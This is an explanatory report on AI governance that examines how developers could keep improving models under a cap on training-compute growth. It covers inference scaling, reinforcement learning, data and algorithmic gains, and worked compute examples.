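# How AI developers could keep raising capability under a cap on training-compute growth

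## What a cap on training-compute growth limits

A cap on training-compute growth lets the compute used in the largest permitted AI training run rise by at most a fixed factor each year. Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce a model. AI developers have increased training compute severalfold a year for more than a decade, and larger runs have mostly produced better models. People who want AI to advance more slowly therefore see training compute as something governments could restrict.

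Training compute is only one way to raise capability. A developer that reaches the cap can still spend money on better data, better methods, or more compute each time the model answers a question. How much a cap would slow AI progress depends mostly on how well these other inputs can substitute for additional training compute.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing the total number of operations with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and 20,000 of them would take about half a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In practice the run would take longer,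 because no run keeps its chips at their rated speed. Twice as many chips could perform the same total in half the time, so a cap on FLOP does not limit the size of the data center.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, the compute C is roughly

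C = 6ND

The six comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those, N counts only the parameters in use.)

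The estimate is rough, and Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They don't think the details of measurement matter much when compute grows about fourfold a year. The details would matter more under a cap that doubles each year, because an accounting choice that halves the reported figure would give a developer an extra year of permitted growth.

### From pretraining to use

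Developers train and use a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

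Pretraining used to take nearly all the training compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Since then, reasoning models have made reinforcement learning a major use of compute.

Developers track pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw pretrained model compresses the information in text, and notes that it does not depend on the RL that follows.

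The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes training as compressing the data into the model, with the detail limited by the model's capacity, among other things. On this view, more compute lowers the loss because developers can use it to train a larger model, which can hold finer detail, or to train on more data, which contains more detail to learn, or both. A common explanation for the diminishing returns is that the easy gains come first. Grammar and common facts appear everywhere, so a small model learns them early. The remaining patterns are rarer, so each one helps with fewer predictions and takes more examples to learn. Because the loss averages over an enormous number of such patterns, it falls smoothly, and developers can forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones.

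The blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* cites a 2020 OpenAI measurement by Kaplan and colleagues, in which using ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent. Cutting it by another 16 percent takes ten times as many again. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) also describes progress as predictable but with diminishing returns, and adds that "compute" in these laws is an abstraction that leaves out many details of how the work gets done.

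A developer that a cap limits to an eighth of the compute gets a model that is much less than eight times worse, but small differences in loss can matter. Heim and Koessler say only that improvements in loss "tend to correlate" with improvements in capabilities, and no one can promise much more than that.

### Two kinds of inference

A cap might apply very differently to two kinds of inference. In one, a model answers users' questions. In the other, a model generates material during training, and it or its successor then learns from that material. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on how shifting compute from pretraining to inference affects regulation, discusses the two separately and predicts different consequences for each.

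AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, shows how inference can be part of training. A model looks at the board, suggests likely moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure calls the model thousands of times to explore moves and replies, and so plays better than the model could alone. Two copies of this combination play 25,000 games against each other. The developer then trains the model to predict the combination's choices, which makes the model stronger, and repeats the process. The thousands of calls are mechanically inference, but they are used to produce a better model. Language-model developers do something similar when they have a model attempt a programming problem many times and train on the attempts that pass the tests.

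Inference uses about 2N FLOP per token, since it doesn't update the parameters. Generating 10 trillion tokens of practice material with the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model would therefore use 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in its original training run. Whether that compute counts toward the cap depends on the legal definition of training compute. Answering users' questions would not ordinarily count, even though generating 100 trillion tokens of answers would use as much compute as the original training run.

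Chips do the same work in training and inference, so the two kinds of compute aren't physically distinct. A developer can also serve an answer today and train on it next month.

### Cap, ceiling or threshold

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law sets a figure of 10^26 FLOP. If that figure is a reporting threshold, the developer notifies the regulator, takes on any resulting duties, and trains the model. If it is a fixed ceiling, the law prohibits the training run. If it is the starting level of a growth cap that doubles each year, the developer must wait until year 3, when the limit reaches 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

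Existing law has mostly used thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and secure it, among other things. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something closer to a ceiling. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training to halt dangerous advances, rather than only pace them. The 2023 proposal *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would have capped growth in the compute used for training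 runs at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

In AI 2040, a 2026 scenario about a negotiated slowdown, nations limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. Governments impose this limit by trading permits for compute and robots, as the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The limit does not set the size of a training run.

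A cap on compute growth relies more heavily on the FLOP count than a compute threshold does. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look. They argue that the measure is hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less compute will generally end up with a weaker model, provided the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. That condition is manageable for a filter, since regulators can adjust the threshold as methods improve and can test the models it catches. A growth cap, however, has to keep working for years, while developers have a strong incentive to change the architecture, the algorithm and anything else the rule doesn't restrict.

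### A running example

The following figures are hypothetical. The cap limits the largest training run to 10^26 FLOP in year 0 and doubles each year. Without the cap, the largest runs would start at the same size and grow fourfold a year. The last column shows the gap if they grew fivefold instead.

| Year | Largest capped run (FLOP) | Largest uncapped run (FLOP) | Gap | Gap at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
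| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 16 | 39 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 32 | 98 |

The cap in this example also amounts to a delay. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year and the cap allows one, so a training run that would have happened in year 3 happens in year 6, and one that would have happened in year 5 happens in year 10.

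The example's fourfold annual growth is a little low by the recent record. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 around that estimate, so the example is at the bottom of the range. Because the difference compounds, the five-year gap at fivefold growth is 98, about three times the gap at fourfold growth.

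Growth in training compute will probably slow even without a cap. Part of the increase came from longer training runs, whose length grew by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and it expected the trend to reach that limit around 2027. Without that factor, growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6 times. The leading companies have also been increasing their share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once that share is large. Fourfold annual growth is a fair guess for the next few years, but it may be too high after that.

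A cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP in year 0 would forbid a run the size of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is the largest run in one of Epoch AI's undated summaries. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. The cap would have allowed those runs. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

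### What the cap leaves free

If the largest run can't grow as fast as a developer would like, these are the other ways to raise capability:

- spend more compute on each answer, so that a fixed model reasons for longer or makes several attempts;
- do more reinforcement learning, to whatever extent the cap does not count it;
- train a smaller model on more data, which makes it cheaper to run and leaves more compute for inference;
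- train one model on the outputs of another, so that a new model inherits abilities someone has already paid for;
- improve the training data;
- find algorithms that get more out of each FLOP;
- use AI systems to do the research that produces all of the above.

Researchers often compare such different things by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same benefit. Patel and Han (2026) did this for two items on the list in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models, with at most 10^19 FLOP each, using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0-fold and better recipes gave 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold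 a year. These runs were ten million times smaller than the year-0 limit in the running example, so the result may not carry over to the frontier.

That 1.9 should not be counted against the twofold yearly gap in the example, because developers were already making these improvements without a cap, and an uncapped developer would keep benefiting from them too.

Suppose the cap reduces growth in training compute from two doublings a year to one, and improvements in the other inputs are together worth one more doubling of compute a year. The cap then halves the doublings that come from compute but cuts the total by only a third, from three a year to two, so capability keeps rising. To return to the old pace, developers would need to get a second doubling each year from the other inputs.

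A substitute can offset a cap that keeps binding only if it keeps improving year after year. A one-time gain could offset the cap only for a while. For example, a new technique might give a one-time gain worth eight times the compute, and developers might not have used it if they could have trained bigger models. It would close the gap completely in year 3, but by year 6 the gap in compute would have grown to 64-fold, and the developer would again be behind by a factor of eight.

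## Spending more compute on each answer

A developer that can't train a bigger model can run its existing one for longer on each answer. Researchers call this inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists the usual methods: deliberating longer, drawing multiple samples, searching over partial solutions, and verifying or reranking the results. Developers combine these methods and also run many copies of a model as a team.

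### Longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. If it answers a hard question immediately, it can do very little arithmetic to find the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each new token can build on the earlier ones, so the model can work out a partial result, detect a mistake and try another approach. Producing ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much compute, and somewhat more when the text gets very long, because the model also processes the earlier text when it generates each new token.

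In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares pretraining to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets for a particular job. A model that answers immediately is like an employee who has to write a report in a single draft. With ten times as much inference, the model can write a draft, criticize it, reorganize it and show the user only the final version.

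Developers train models to reason at length, mostly with reinforcement learning, because models don't automatically make good use of extra inference compute. Some of the apparent gain from that compute therefore comes from training.

### Many tries at the same problem

A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

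1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 92 percent. Ten attempts would give about 40 percent, and it takes 90 to reach 99 percent. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

This formula works for a single problem, but Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that it is too optimistic if p is an average over many problems. Suppose the model solves half the problems 10 percent of the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate is still 5 percent, but 50 attempts now solve only about half the problems, and further attempts add almost nothing. All samples come from the same model, so they share its gaps in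 knowledge and habitual mistakes. Repeated sampling can only find answers that the model already has some chance of producing.

The developer also has to find the right answer among the 50. Picking one at random brings the success rate back to 5 percent. The developer can run tests on a program, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Other tasks need a substitute, such as a vote among the answers or a second model to judge them.

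A vote takes the most common of a model's sampled answers. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over 101 samples is then right about 98 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same vote is right about 2 percent of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent, which helps only when its most common answer is correct.

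A judge that makes mistakes also limits the gain, and harder problems require a more accurate judge. Suppose 5 percent of answers are right, and the judge accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, however many samples the developer takes. On a harder problem, where only one answer in a thousand is right, the same judge would accept about 50 wrong answers for every right one.

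*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model that compares drawing more samples with training on more data. Drawing more samples is the better use of compute when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This is a drawback for a developer under a cap, who would most like to use inference on problems too hard for its current model.

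### Search and teams of agents

Search applies the checker to partial solutions. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, only one complete attempt in 1,024 will succeed on average. If the developer can check each step before continuing, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole problem takes about 20 single-step tries. AlphaGo Zero searches this way when it explores moves and replies, using its own estimate of who will win instead of a perfect checker. Search works well when bad steps can be detected early, which is not possible in many problems. For example, a wrong approach to a research question may look fine for weeks.

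A team of agents splits a large job among many copies of a model, each with its own tools and part of the work. The team can take on jobs too long for one copy to keep track of, and one agent can check another's output, but the agents also have to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

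### How much training compute inference can replace

Researchers have tried to measure how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. The standard early estimate comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023), which predates reasoning models. Summarizing the research on this trade-off in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

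Another early result is that a small model given extra inference can beat a much larger one. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, says fourteen times larger, a figure that appears to come from work by Charlie Snell and colleagues on the best use of test-time compute. The larger model in this comparison runs at its standard settings, but a developer could give it extra inference too.

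Reasoning models then brought a jump in performance. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of the jump by fitting a curve that related the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Across three math and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, Epoch's central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100.

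Only part of that tenfold gain came from inference. Epoch AI separated the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. It assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The two effects contributed about equally and they multiply, so each was a gain of roughly threefold. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, so its exchange rate was at or below the bottom of Ord's range.

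The most direct recent measurement comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference can substitute for one order of magnitude of training compute, but these two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude.

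A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, however, so each token takes less compute to generate. If it had a third as many, as compute-optimal training would suggest, generating 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. The rate could also be much too high or too low, because the comparison is between different companies' models, which differ in much besides training compute, and many of the training figures are outside estimates.

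Suppose the developer in the running example tries to close the whole gap with inference compute. The table shows how many times as much compute it would need per task as an uncapped developer, at three exchange rates.

| Year | Gap in training compute | If 10× inference replaces 10× training | If 14× inference replaces 10× training | If 10× inference replaces 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
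| 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 78 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 55 | 1,400 |

At the worst of these rates, the developer would use up Ord's "few orders of magnitude" by about year 5. At the better rates they would last longer, provided the uncapped developer hadn't already used them up.

Benchmark scores rise roughly logarithmically with the token budget, so each doubling adds a similar number of points until the gains eventually stop. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every half-year of model releases, and in most half-years the run that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score. Models trained with more compute also scored better at every token budget. Those results are for single runs of a benchmark, though, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that they don't capture repeated sampling and filtering, which may keep improving results for longer when there is a good way to check answers.

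The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. The larger model tended to have the advantage on the harder benchmarks. The comparison covers only one pair of models at a few effort settings, but it fits the theoretical result on judges and suggests that inference will be a poor substitute for training on many of the hardest tasks.

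In Epoch AI's comparison, reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks. Scores barely rose on a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photo was taken, while math and programming scores rose far more. Epoch AI suspects, but isn't sure, that much of the difference comes from how easy the answers are to check, since developers can train on answers they can check. But reasoning models also led on a test of open-ended, creative answers, which nobody can check the way they would check a proof.

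### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check, written in the programming language Lean. Dozens of AI agents produced it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines and relies on about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

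The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the lab behind it, describes the central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and others could see which pieces were ready to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, one agent found an error in another's planned proof, and the second agent dropped the plan.

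Lean is close to an ideal checker. It rejects any proof with a gap, so thousands of wrong attempts waste only compute. The agents also had existing literature to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that Lean accepts it. He writes in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog, that the proof follows the early literature and "adds nothing" mathematically, but shows what automatic formalization can now do.

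In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was a seventh as long. One agent led, the other 999 helped, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

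Neither run shows how much of the achievement came from inference. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to keep the model and the tools the same and vary only the number of tokens. In the first project, better coordination turned failure into success. The second run used a newer model, and Anthropic also supplied 60 statements that broke the theorem into milestones, along with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The drop in tokens could have come from any of these. The runs do establish that a fixed model can turn billions of tokens into a single coherent result when it has a reliable checker and a way to divide the work.

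Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but with the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, the project's 6 billion output tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP used to train it. Reading the input would add to this, perhaps by a lot, since agents keep rereading files and notes. Caparelli Piochi warns that the total inference in agentic work can far exceed a model's training budget. That is plausible for all of a model's users together, but this project probably used far less than the training budget, even though it was very large by current standards.

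### Cost and waiting time

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for extra inference on every task. Ord gives the example of a system that would cost $1 an hour to run if its abilities came from pretraining. It might cost $10,000 an hour if two GPT generations' worth of improvement had to come from inference instead. The same chips can also run fewer copies of the system, and with a hundred times the inference per task, they can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. In an extreme case Ord describes, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle that a child could do in a few minutes.

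Whether longer answers take less compute than a larger training run depends on how many answers the model gives. A 1,000-token answer from the hypothetical model takes 10^15 FLOP. Making every answer ten times longer would add 9 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, while training with ten times the compute would add 9 × 10^26 FLOP once. Longer answers would therefore use less compute for up to about 100 billion answers. This ignores the extra compute needed to run the bigger model, which favors longer answers a little more. A chatbot with a billion users could pass that number in a few months, but a company that wants better answers to a million research questions would stay far below it. If a cap rules out the larger training run, the company may be willing to use far more compute on inference than that run would have added.

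The Fermat runs were affordable by this standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the first run's output would cost $240,000 and the second's about $80,000, excluding input tokens. Buzzard's human project has £1 million in funding over five years.

Waiting time is a separate limit. A single chain of reasoning has to run in order, because each token depends on the ones before it. At a hypothetical 50 tokens per second, a million tokens take more than five hours and 100 million take 23 days. Developers can pay for speed. Fable 5.2's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. They gain much more by running attempts or agents in parallel, when the work allows it. In the second Fermat run, the 1,000 agents worked a total of 28,700 hours, which would have taken a single agent more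 than three years. Few jobs can be divided so easily, and adding agents can't speed up experiments in the outside world.

### Which gains recur

Reasoning models brought a mostly one-time gain. Every leading developer already has it in late 2026, so it would not close any of the gap in the running example. Adding a vote, a better checker or a platform like Prove2Me also brings a one-time gain, although developers may keep finding more such improvements.

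Raising the token budget for each task improves scores until they peak. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores at a given budget have risen over time and that the budget at which they peak has generally grown, so the gains available from inference aren't fixed. The data don't show why, but better reasoning training is a likely cause. If so, inference can keep adding capability only if developers also keep improving the models.

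*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) roughly estimates how much capability growth has come from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. That figure includes gains from both post-training and inference, so the recurring contribution of inference alone is probably smaller. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or would hold if a cap pushed developers to put much more effort into these methods.

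Developers can keep raising the budget only if inference keeps getting cheaper or they get more chips, and both are happening. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has been falling by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate varies widely with the method, and much of the fall comes from smaller models and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that growth continued, a developer handling a constant number of tasks could make the yearly increases in the table even at the worst exchange rate, until more tokens stopped helping, but it would have little capacity left for new users.

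## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to use longer reasoning and also improves its answers at a fixed length. A developer under a cap could therefore keep applying RL to an existing pretrained model for as long as the model keeps improving and the cap allows it.

### One round of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup, which they used to train models on math problems. One round goes like this:

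1. The developer picks 48 problems with known answers.
2. The model attempts each problem 16 times. Each attempt, called a rollout, can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each rollout a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The developer adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

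The updated model then attempts another batch of problems, and the cycle repeats, in their longest runs more than 7,000 times.

The average in step 4 covers only the attempts at one problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and the update reinforces a right attempt three times as strongly as it discourages a wrong one. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the update. They also permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time.

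RL depends heavily on what the pretrained model can already do. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 16 attempts have only a 15 percent chance of including a success. At 0.1 percent, the chance is under 2 percent, and nearly all the compute spent on that problem is wasted. The developer needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves.

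### Chip time and information

The research firm SemiAnalysis calls RL "inference heavy" because the model has to generate many answers to each question before it can learn from them. Generating these answers, called rollouts, usually takes most of the chip time but may not take most of the FLOP. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. For generation to account for more than half, the developer would have to discard over two-thirds of the tokens, or a smaller share if it also uses models as judges.

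Generation takes so much time because it uses chips inefficiently. When a model trains on a finished text, the chips can process all the tokens at once. When the model writes a text, the chips have to produce the tokens in order and spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their rated speed in pretraining and at 5 to 20 percent in RL. If they ran at 5 percent while generating rollouts and 30 percent while training on them, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time, though it is a quarter of the arithmetic. An hour of RL would use less of a FLOP allowance than an hour of pretraining on the same chips, even if the law counted every rollout.

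Developers can recover some of the lost time. Khatri and colleagues use separate groups of chips for generation and training. The generating chips receive new parameters as soon as these are ready and use them to continue half-written answers, instead of waiting for a round to finish. With this method, the model reached about the same final performance using much less compute.

RL also provides little information for the compute it uses. The 768 rollouts in one round can contain 11 million tokens, but marking each answer right or wrong yields at most 768 bits. In pretraining, 11 million tokens would give the model 11 million predictions to learn from. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

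This ratio probably makes RL look worse than it is. Much of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with solving problems, while a score in RL directly measures whether an approach worked. RL can also lead the model to approaches that aren't in any training text, as it did for AlphaGo Zero in Go.

### Similar loss, different scores

The clearest evidence that RL can replace growth in pretraining comes from Kaplan, who compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and the Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) give the figures. The last column adds the scores from Epoch AI's public index.

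| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 140 | 142 |

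("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.)

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, though their losses differed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points more. At that rate, a loss difference of 0.002 would account for less than one point. So o1 and o3 gained more from what OpenAI did after pretraining than GPT-4.5 gained from better pretraining. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against relying on a loss limit alone, describing loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

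Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. That seems right, but the table can't show how much of the gap came from RL. The reasoning models also used a lot of extra inference, since the public index tested o1 and o3 at high reasoning effort and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 reasoning tokens. Developers also change other parts of post-training between models, including the fine-tuning examples. And because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much RL compute these models used, nobody can use the point gains to calculate how much pretraining compute a given amount of RL compute can replace.

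Estimates differ on how much of the improvement comes from RL and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains. Ord looked at the same model's results on competition math and attributed most of the improvement to reasoning about 30 times longer, with a smaller gain from RL at a fixed reasoning length. But the earlier Sonnet couldn't have made good use of a chain of thought that long, so some of the gain from longer reasoning is also due to RL.

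The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is a cleaner case, since neither model has an extended thinking mode. Anthropic gained 3 or 4 points there without better pretraining or long reasoning, a much smaller gain than o1's.

### How returns diminish

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL scales. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

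R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A hypothetical model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent and a B of 1, would reach 40 percent at C_mid, 50 percent with three times as much compute and 56 percent with nine times as much.

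Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. However, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the models in the study were far smaller than frontier models.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and a developer can raise it by changing any of these. Doing part of the model's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, beat the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute.

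That last result suggests that, for a developer under a cap, a limit on pretraining also makes RL less productive. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found something similar with its Composer 2 model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also treats the two stages as linked. It uses chess, because software can check every move, and cites earlier evidence that post-training gains can level off as compute in both stages grows.

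RL may mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on math problems. They measured each model's success rate on one try and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 tries. The most common pattern was that training raised the first and lowered the second. The trained model solved problems more consistently, but the original model could solve a wider range of them given enough attempts.

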